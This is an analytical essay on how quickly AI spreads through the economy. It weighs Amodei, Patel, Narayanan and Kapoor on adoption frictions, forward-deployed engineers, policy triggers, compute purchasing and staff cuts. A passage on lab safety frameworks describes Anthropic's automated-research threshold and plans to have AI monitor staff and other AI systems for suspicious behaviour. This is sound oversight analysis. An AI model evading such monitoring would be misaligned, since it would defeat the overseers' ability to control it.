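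His best evidence that frictions are real is the adoption of Claude Code. A developer can set it up easily, but start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company needs approval from its legal, security and compliance staff. Its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Both companies can buy the same model on the same day, so a missing capability can't easily explain the difference, though it could explain some of it if the large company's old code is harder for the model to work with.

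Another of Amodei's figures supports Patel. Amodei told him that coding models were making Anthropic perhaps 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic has no supplier to negotiate with, knows its own models better than anyone, and was already using AI to write 90% of its code, so the gain was probably limited mostly by work the models could not yet do. The estimate predates several generations of models, and Amodei expected the speed-up to keep growing.

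Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei does not think slow customers are the only thing keeping today's AI from being a full substitute for people. He expects AI companies to earn trillions of dollars one or two years after AI reaches that level, or five at most, while Patel expects adopting such AI to be easier than hiring. Patel thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. Amodei sees a good chance that it will be solved within a year or two, and thinks AI could earn trillions without it.

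Amodei's spending is consistent with his view. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and he said the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew one year later than planned. A chief executive who expected instant adoption would order more. But he gave the bankruptcy warning while explaining why Anthropic had bought less than some rivals, so he had a reason to stress the uncertainty.

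### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a better model can do little to shorten the most important delays. In a passage that AI Futures quotes, they say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that an AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

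They add that earlier software has already sped up the parts of work that are easiest to automate, and that regulation often causes the delays that remain. In law, faster work may not help, because if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each also has to answer twice as many.

One of their own examples suggests that some habits are easy to change. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. This happened because OpenAI had removed the need to choose, not because users had learned anything new. A forecaster who had treated the 1% as a measure of how fast people learn would have been badly wrong.

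AI Futures replies that AI is general and humanlike enough to fit into existing work with little effort, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures mostly count mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The study AI Futures relies on reports a much higher figure, 76% of doctors, so the result depends heavily on what a survey counts as clinical use. The 12% and 76% figures are also too old to show what doctors do now.

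The deeper disagreement is over whether AI could change the institutions themselves. AI Futures expects laboratories with superintelligent AI to use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. An AI could draft a reform and argue for it well, but officials would still have to agree, and some would distrust advice from a system that benefits from the change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

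### What a better system does to each friction

A more capable AI may remove a friction, shift it to another person or step, or leave it much as it was.

| Friction | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical integration | Mostly removes it | AI can write connecting code and convert old records, but someone must grant it access |
| Organisational change | Shifts it | AI can design and teach a new procedure, but managers must choose it and staff must follow it |
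| Law and liability | Shifts it | AI can prepare evidence and applications faster, so they wait for regulators, insurers and courts |
| Physical inputs | Shifts it | Better software gets more out of existing machines, until there are too few machines |
| Demand | Leaves it | How much more people want at a lower price depends mainly on them |
| Political resistance | Leaves or increases it | An AI that can do more threatens more people's jobs |

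Even technical integration depends partly on people. Amodei mentioned old software that checks a program before release and has to be rewritten so that an AI agent can work with it. The model can do the rewriting, but someone has to notice the problem and ask. Permissions are harder, because access to a company's payroll makes an agent more useful but also lets it do more damage. Better agents may therefore face stricter security reviews.

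Automating physical work may depend more on AI capability than it seems to. Patel argues that robotics is mainly a software problem, because people with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. If he is right, better AI could put existing robots to much wider use. But factories would still have to build the millions of additional robots needed for a large change in physical work.

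Political resistance to an AI system can continue after the system has been shown to work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars, despite their better safety record, and bans on AI-enabled legal advice. Some of this resistance protects the public and some protects incomes, and a better model alone would not settle either dispute.

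### Coding agents as the most favourable case

Software development has unusually few of these frictions. Developers can install a coding agent and connect it to other systems themselves, and tests catch many of its mistakes. The agent also has less to learn on the job. Patel suggested that a company's code serves as its memory, because much of what a new engineer spends months learning is already written down. Amodei agreed that the model can learn this by reading. Few other jobs leave such a complete record, so success in coding is weak evidence that AI will fit as easily into sales or nursing.

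The gains can be very large where a team reorganises around the agents. *How agentic AI is rewiring Amazon’s teams and upending its traditions* (2026) describes six engineers who rebuilt the software that runs AI models on Bedrock, an Amazon service, in 76 days. Amazon had expected the project to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. The team finished five to seven times sooner than planned and used about 15 engineer-months of work instead of 360 to 540, a 24- to 36-fold reduction. This is a single project that Amazon had reason to publicise, and the comparison is with a plan rather than a second team. Even so, the reduction is so large that a bad estimate is unlikely to explain all of it.

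The same article cites a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries, which found that AI's impact depended more on whether an organisation had restructured around AI than on individual skill. Microsoft sells AI to organisations, but the result matches the older evidence on computers. Coding agents seem to have made reorganisation more rewarding and, for small teams, quicker, but it is still necessary.

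### Medicine as a less favourable case

Designing a drug faster does little to shorten its trials, as rentosertib shows, and an approved drug still has to reach patients. Amodei told Patel that COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, despite enormous urgency. He said people are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places about 50 years after the vaccine arrived. He considers polio the hardest case and does not expect most uses of AI to take nearly as long.

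Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials limit the speed of medical progress, but they object to ending the analysis there. They ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs by computer simulation, and whether regulators could work differently. This improves on treating institutions as fixed. AI might supply the simulations and so speed its own adoption in medicine too. Regulators would first need to compare the simulations' predictions with the results of many real trials, and those trials would take as long as they do now. A forecast of rapid cures should therefore include the time regulators would need to come to trust the simulations.

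### Engineers placed with customers

AI companies now spend heavily on getting customers to use their existing products, largely through **forward-deployed engineers**, who work inside a customer's organisation and build the supplier's product into its systems. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) traces the role to the software company Palantir and reports that job postings for it rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) counts more than 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026, still a small number for a whole economy.

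| Company | Deployment business | Money committed | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Deployment Company, launched May 2026 | More than $4 billion | About 150 from its first acquisition, hundreds after its second |
| Anthropic | Ode, with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman | Part of a $1.5 billion venture | About 160 |
| Amazon | A unit of Amazon Web Services, announced June 2026 | $1 billion | Thousands |

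The figures come from OpenAI (2026), Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), Parekh's *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026), and Quartz (2026).

OpenAI's engineers first look for where AI could be most valuable to the customer. They then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, connect the models to its data, tools and controls, and test the result before staff rely on it. OpenAI also offers to redesign the workflows. This work closely resembles the training and redesign that made up most of the cost of resource-planning software in the 1990s.

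The spending is good evidence that the frictions are real, because these companies have more confidence in AI's abilities than almost anyone and would save billions if their models could do the installation. Patel could reply, with some justification, that the engineers make up for what the models can't do, such as learning a firm's habits. But engineers also persuade managers to change a workflow, which a more capable model might not manage alone. The companies have a commercial motive for the spending too, since a customer whose systems depend on one supplier's engineers is less likely to switch.

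It is less clear that this approach can remove the frictions for most firms. Quartz reports Amazon will send five or six engineers to each client for cycles of about 45 days. If Amazon had 3,000 engineers in groups of six, they could serve 500 clients at a time, or about 4,000 a year. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products, and Amazon's engineers would need about 250 years to serve a million firms once. The method can spread through the economy only if each deployment needs much less human work or many more companies learn to do it.

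Suppliers are trying to reduce that work. Amazon promises to shorten deployments "from months to days", which sounds optimistic given a 45-day cycle. According to CIO Dive, its engineers start each project and AI agents are meant to continue it after the engineers leave. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes a reusable set of tools that improves with every project. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* reports that Google thinks AI can automate some of the job. IT Brief Australia describes Google agents that run for up to seven days and keep a record of earlier decisions, which might help with the firm-specific knowledge Patel thinks AI lacks. These are mostly suppliers' descriptions of their own products, so they show what the companies are attempting but don't yet show how well it works.

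### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that until "strong AGI" exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, and industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI and build new workflows. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the results would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

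This definition comes close to describing a drop-in worker, so Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of Patel's conditional claim. They dispute that a laboratory could build such a system before the economy had used its predecessors widely. In their view, an AI learns to work reliably in the world through long use, so slow adoption would also delay the AI that is supposed to speed it up. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect automated research inside laboratories to produce such a system before its predecessors are widely used. At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier.

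None of the five would have been very surprised if AI still could not dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, even though they thought it might surpass experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Their statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future but found none. Higher test scores and gradual adoption over the next few years therefore fit both views, and telling them apart requires more specific measurements. The five said they were working on some.

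### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful measurement would be how much human work it takes to deploy AI at similar customers as models improve. Six engineers working for 45 days is about nine engineer-months. Suppose six of those months go to technical work and three to getting agreement, changing procedures and training staff. The second column below shows the total if each new generation of models halves only the technical work, and the third shows the total if each generation halves all of it.

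| Model generation | Engineer-months if only technical work halves | Engineer-months if all work halves |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 6 | 4.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Tenth | 3.0 | 0.02 |

The figures in both columns fall quickly at first, so an early drop in deployment time would not show that AI can overcome every friction. Suppliers would need to record the technical and organisational work separately. They would also need to deploy an older model at some similar customers to separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of practice. Engineers get faster with practice and can reuse their tools, which would speed adoption even if the model stayed the same.

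Researchers could test Patel's claim by tracking when AI use rises within firms. If a firm's use jumps within weeks of a new model's release and the firm hasn't changed its procedures, the old model probably lacked something the firm needed. If use keeps rising for a year on the same model, the firm was probably still learning or reorganising. AI companies now replace their models so often that the second pattern is hard to observe, but a few large customers could make it easier to see by keeping an older model running in some departments.

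A forecaster can also track how long after start-ups large companies adopt each new product. If the delay shrinks from many months to a few weeks, AI is probably helping with reviews and training, or large companies have learned to approve AI tools faster. If it stays the same through several generations of much better models, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Another test is whether customers can manage without the engineers once they leave, as Amazon expects. If a customer has to call them back for every new workflow, the AI is nothing like a drop-in worker.

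According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is almost over, and people could easily disagree about whether today's agents qualify. A better test would specify in advance the tasks, the success rate and the amount of setup allowed.

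## Deciding whether to act on capability, adoption or measured effects

Many people have to make decisions before anyone can tell how quickly AI will spread. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

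One way to manage the dilemma is to choose a **trigger**, an observation fixed in advance that sets off a decision. It can be a capability, a level of adoption, or a measured effect such as a rise in unemployment. The best trigger depends on the decision, especially on how long the response takes.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different kinds of policy.

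| Policy | Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A demonstrated capability | A dangerous model is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it |
| Research, infrastructure and skills | None, because support should be continuous | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages or productivity | Governments can measure these effects and adjust the help |

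The advice on security suits harms that a few users can cause. Sarma and colleagues add that governments should ask whether a new capability actually helps attackers more than defenders, since practical barriers may remain. A worrying test result therefore calls for immediate investigation, but not always for new rules.

Sarma and colleagues say that governments need years to pass laws, set aside money for unemployment insurance and expand retraining. Governments should therefore build these programmes for workers early, before people lose their jobs, and use observed effects only to decide when to switch them on.

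Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are more realistic, because officials can't foresee every circumstance, but they also make it easier to reassess and then do nothing.

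### Comparing the response time with the gap

The rule underneath this advice compares two lengths of time. Suppose a response takes R years to prepare, and the consequence follows G years after the capability appears. If a government starts work when the capability appears, it will be ready in time only if R is no greater than G. If it also takes D years to notice the capability, the condition becomes

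D + R ≤ G

A government that waits for measured effects before acting will always act too late for the first of them. This may be acceptable if the harm builds slowly. Suppose AI eliminates 10% of jobs evenly over ten years, and help for workers takes three years to arrange. If the government starts when the first jobs disappear, 3% of jobs will be gone by the time help arrives. If the same losses take only two years, all 10% will be gone before help arrives.

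Usually nobody knows G, so the decision depends on probabilities. Suppose a response takes three years, and the gap between capability and consequence is one year with a probability of 25%, four years with 50%, and ten years with 25%. A government that waits for the capability will be late only if the gap is one year, which happens a quarter of the time. If being late costs 100, the average cost of waiting is

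0.25 × 100 = 25

Preparing early is therefore worthwhile if it costs 10 more than starting when the capability appears, but not if it costs 40 more. The extra cost could come from equipment that becomes obsolete or rules that turn out to address the wrong problem.

| Probability of a one-year gap | Average cost of waiting | Prepare early at a cost of 10? | Prepare early at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
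| 5% | 5 | No | No |
| 10% | 10 | Break-even | No |
| 25% | 25 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 40 | Yes | Break-even |
| 60% | 60 | Yes | Yes |

A response that takes three years would be in time whether AI transforms the economy in four years or ten, so how the remaining probability divides between those dates doesn't affect this decision. People who disagree strongly about which date is more likely could still agree on the decision.

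If the response takes as long as five years, the government will also be late when the gap is four years. Waiting then costs 75 on average, so preparing early is worthwhile even at a cost of 40. Underestimating how long it takes to pass a law can therefore lead to as bad a decision as misjudging AI.

The calculation so far assumes that the capability will arrive. If the chance of that is only 30%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, so waiting is better than preparing early even if preparing costs only 10. With a one-year gap, a government that needs three years to respond must start two years before the capability exists to be ready in time, so it has to rely on a forecast.

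The government may be able to do only the slow part of the preparation early. Suppose drafting the law and building the payment system in advance adds 8 to the cost and leaves less than a year's work. The government could then wait for the capability before doing the rest and still be in time in all three cases. This is usually better than preparing fully or not at all, and is close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend for workers.

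The rule can justify almost any precaution if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is 10,000, even a 1% chance of being late gives waiting an expected loss of 100, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Sarma and colleagues warn about this, and note that the downsides of acting early are easy to overlook. For example, compliance costs may favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

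### Buying computing capacity ahead of demand

Anthropic orders computing capacity a year or two ahead, and these orders show how hard such a decision can be for a company that expects rapid progress. In February 2026, Amodei explained to Patel the arithmetic behind his warning about bankruptcy. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year. If it kept growing tenfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for $1 trillion of computing a year.

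If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion by then. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion would not save a company that had ordered $1 trillion of capacity. He therefore ordered less than the tenfold trend implied.

Within three months, Anthropic was short of capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew 80-fold. Despite the headline, the 80-fold figure is an annual rate. Revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, which would compound to 81-fold growth over a year. At the planned tenfold annual rate, revenue would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in the quarter, so it was almost 70% above plan. Claude Code users complained about strict usage limits, and Anthropic rented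 an entire data centre from Elon Musk's company, a direct competitor.

Amodei's caution may still have been right despite that shortage, because too little capacity annoys customers, while too much could bankrupt the company. Suppose each unit of unused capacity costs nine times as much as each unit of unmet demand. Then the best order is one that falls short of demand nine times out of ten. An outsider who saw only the shortages would wrongly conclude that the company was bad at forecasting.

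Anthropic has since taken on much larger commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its future cloud computing purchases at $475 billion or more. Anthropic owes much of that however little its customers use, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the commitments equal almost 15 years of revenue at that rate, although revenue is growing very quickly. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

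The company is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. This makes an error in its forecast less dangerous, though it doesn't improve the forecast.

### Staff cuts in expectation of AI

Some companies have cut staff because they expected AI to do the work, and then changed course. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. It had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

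Klarna's experience suggests that the number of chats an AI handles is a poor measure of how many workers a company can do without, since the remaining chats may be the difficult ones. Klarna kept its AI assistant, so the case is not evidence that the AI was useless.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs.

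In a case like this, the company should wait for a measured effect. Cutting jobs takes weeks, so a company loses little by waiting for calls to fall and stay down. Keeping 45 people for another three months would have cost about as much as employing one person for 11 years. Replacing experienced staff who were cut by mistake could easily take longer and cost more.

These cases are famous because they went wrong. A company that cut staff in expectation of AI and managed well would attract less attention, so we can't tell from these cases how often such decisions fail. Following the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have risked the same mistake on a larger scale, because a hospital can close a training programme in a year but needs many more years to replace the doctors it didn't train.

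### Institutions that needed more time

Public institutions have more often acted too late than too early. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly regulated particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the rules they added for general-purpose models began to apply 33 months later, in August 2025. Some governments had wanted such rules before ChatGPT, so the delay came partly from ordinary lawmaking rather than surprise. Even when a law is already under discussion, a response can realistically take almost three years.

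Schools had even less warning. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May, when the chancellor, David Banks, admitted that fear had driven the first reaction. The ban did little lasting harm because the schools could reverse it quickly. They could not have redesigned exams or retrained teachers in the two months after ChatGPT's release.

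In a single week in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, new US claims for unemployment benefits rose from under 300,000 to about 3 million. Congress wanted to replace the wages people had lost, but many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a different supplement for each worker. It therefore added a flat $600 a week for everyone, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Congress had the money and the political will, but nobody could build the software in time. Job losses from AI would probably be slower, but a government that waits for them before upgrading its systems would face the same problem.

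### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

AI laboratories use capability as a trigger in their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind runs tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. This allows for R, because a company that detects a capability only once it has fully developed may have no time to prepare safeguards.

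Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best recent test of the approach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the baseline rate. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

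METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

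Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold increase from a doubling. A doubling alone would not meet the threshold either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, but more staff or computing power could explain some of that.

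On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy sensibly allows this, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished, which makes D large. Anthropic had already admitted that it had noticed one past acceleration only after it happened.

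Acting on expectations reduces D, but it makes the trigger harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not let METR publish some of its forecasts for future models, saying they could help competitors. A company could use the same discretion to declare a threshold met early or to put off declaring it. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some revisions are sensible as tests improve, but each makes it harder to tell whether the company has kept its original promise.

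Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to closer oversight rather than a halt. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work and to have AI look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

Later that month, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back. In terms of the rule, a pause makes G longer instead of R shorter. It can do this for misuse by customers, but a laboratory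 can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so a pause on release alone gains little time against the risks that the research threshold addresses.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Competing governments also have to decide whether to respond to capability or adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that lasting national advantage comes from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. The more common view is that a country gains most by inventing the technology first and dominating the new industry.

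Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and much of the science behind them, but the US overtook the other industrial powers in productivity. Ding attributes this to the widespread use of machine tools in American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but it did not. Ding argues that the US gained more from computers because far more of its industries used them well.

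If Ding is right, a government should track how many ordinary firms use AI productively, not only which country has the best model. It should also train large numbers of people to apply AI, rather than only a few elite researchers. Such training takes years, so by the response-time rule a government should start before it sees itself falling behind. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend steady support for skills whatever the forecast.

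Three historical cases can't separate the effects of diffusion from those of other differences between the countries. The US also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan suffered a financial crisis in the 1990s. The argument also concerns economic power built up over decades, but a country could gain a military or intelligence advantage from a capability that only a few agencies use. And if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead in capability might grow before diffusion has time to matter, which did not happen with machine tools.

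### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation called STABL and set out their position that AI progress is rapid but social change is slow. They place opinions on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both AI's potential and its bottlenecks seriously, which is the missing quadrant of their title. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. Those critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they, too, expect capability alone to determine the outcome.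 People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to treat existing professions and rules as fixed and to resist technology that doesn't fit them.

They want institutions to reform because the established ways of organising work, knowledge and government provide stability but can't serve their purpose unchanged. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely only on aligning models (making them behave as intended) or on restricting access to them. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. A hospital, for example, can keep backups to restore after a cyberattack.

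Under the response-time rule, slow institutions are a reason to begin early, though the position is easy to mistake for a recommendation to wait. If thousands of hospitals need five years to improve their defences and attackers need one year to exploit a new capability, the hospitals have to start four years before the capability arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that calling AI "normal" does not understate its impact, since they consider electricity normal too.

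The plan could still fail if AI changes quickly. Reforming an institution usually involves trying something, observing the result and adjusting, and each round may take a year or more. If AI's abilities change completely between rounds, officials will be adjusting to a system that no longer matters. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late on the shortest credible forecasts, which put human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

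Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that the fastest scenarios are not imminent. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. They also see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, with a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. But AI could double the pace of research without writing a good paper alone, if people choose the questions and AI does most of the programming and testing. The rejected papers are therefore better evidence against fully automated research than against the acceleration Anthropic expects.

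Fast change is a stronger objection to some parts of the programme than to others. Backups and prompt security updates are useful whether a new kind of attack arrives in one year or ten, and nobody has to observe the attack before adopting them. The objection applies much more strongly to reforming drug approval, since regulators need years of trial results before they can trust a new method. They could save some of that time by deciding now what evidence would persuade them and starting to collect it from trials already under way.
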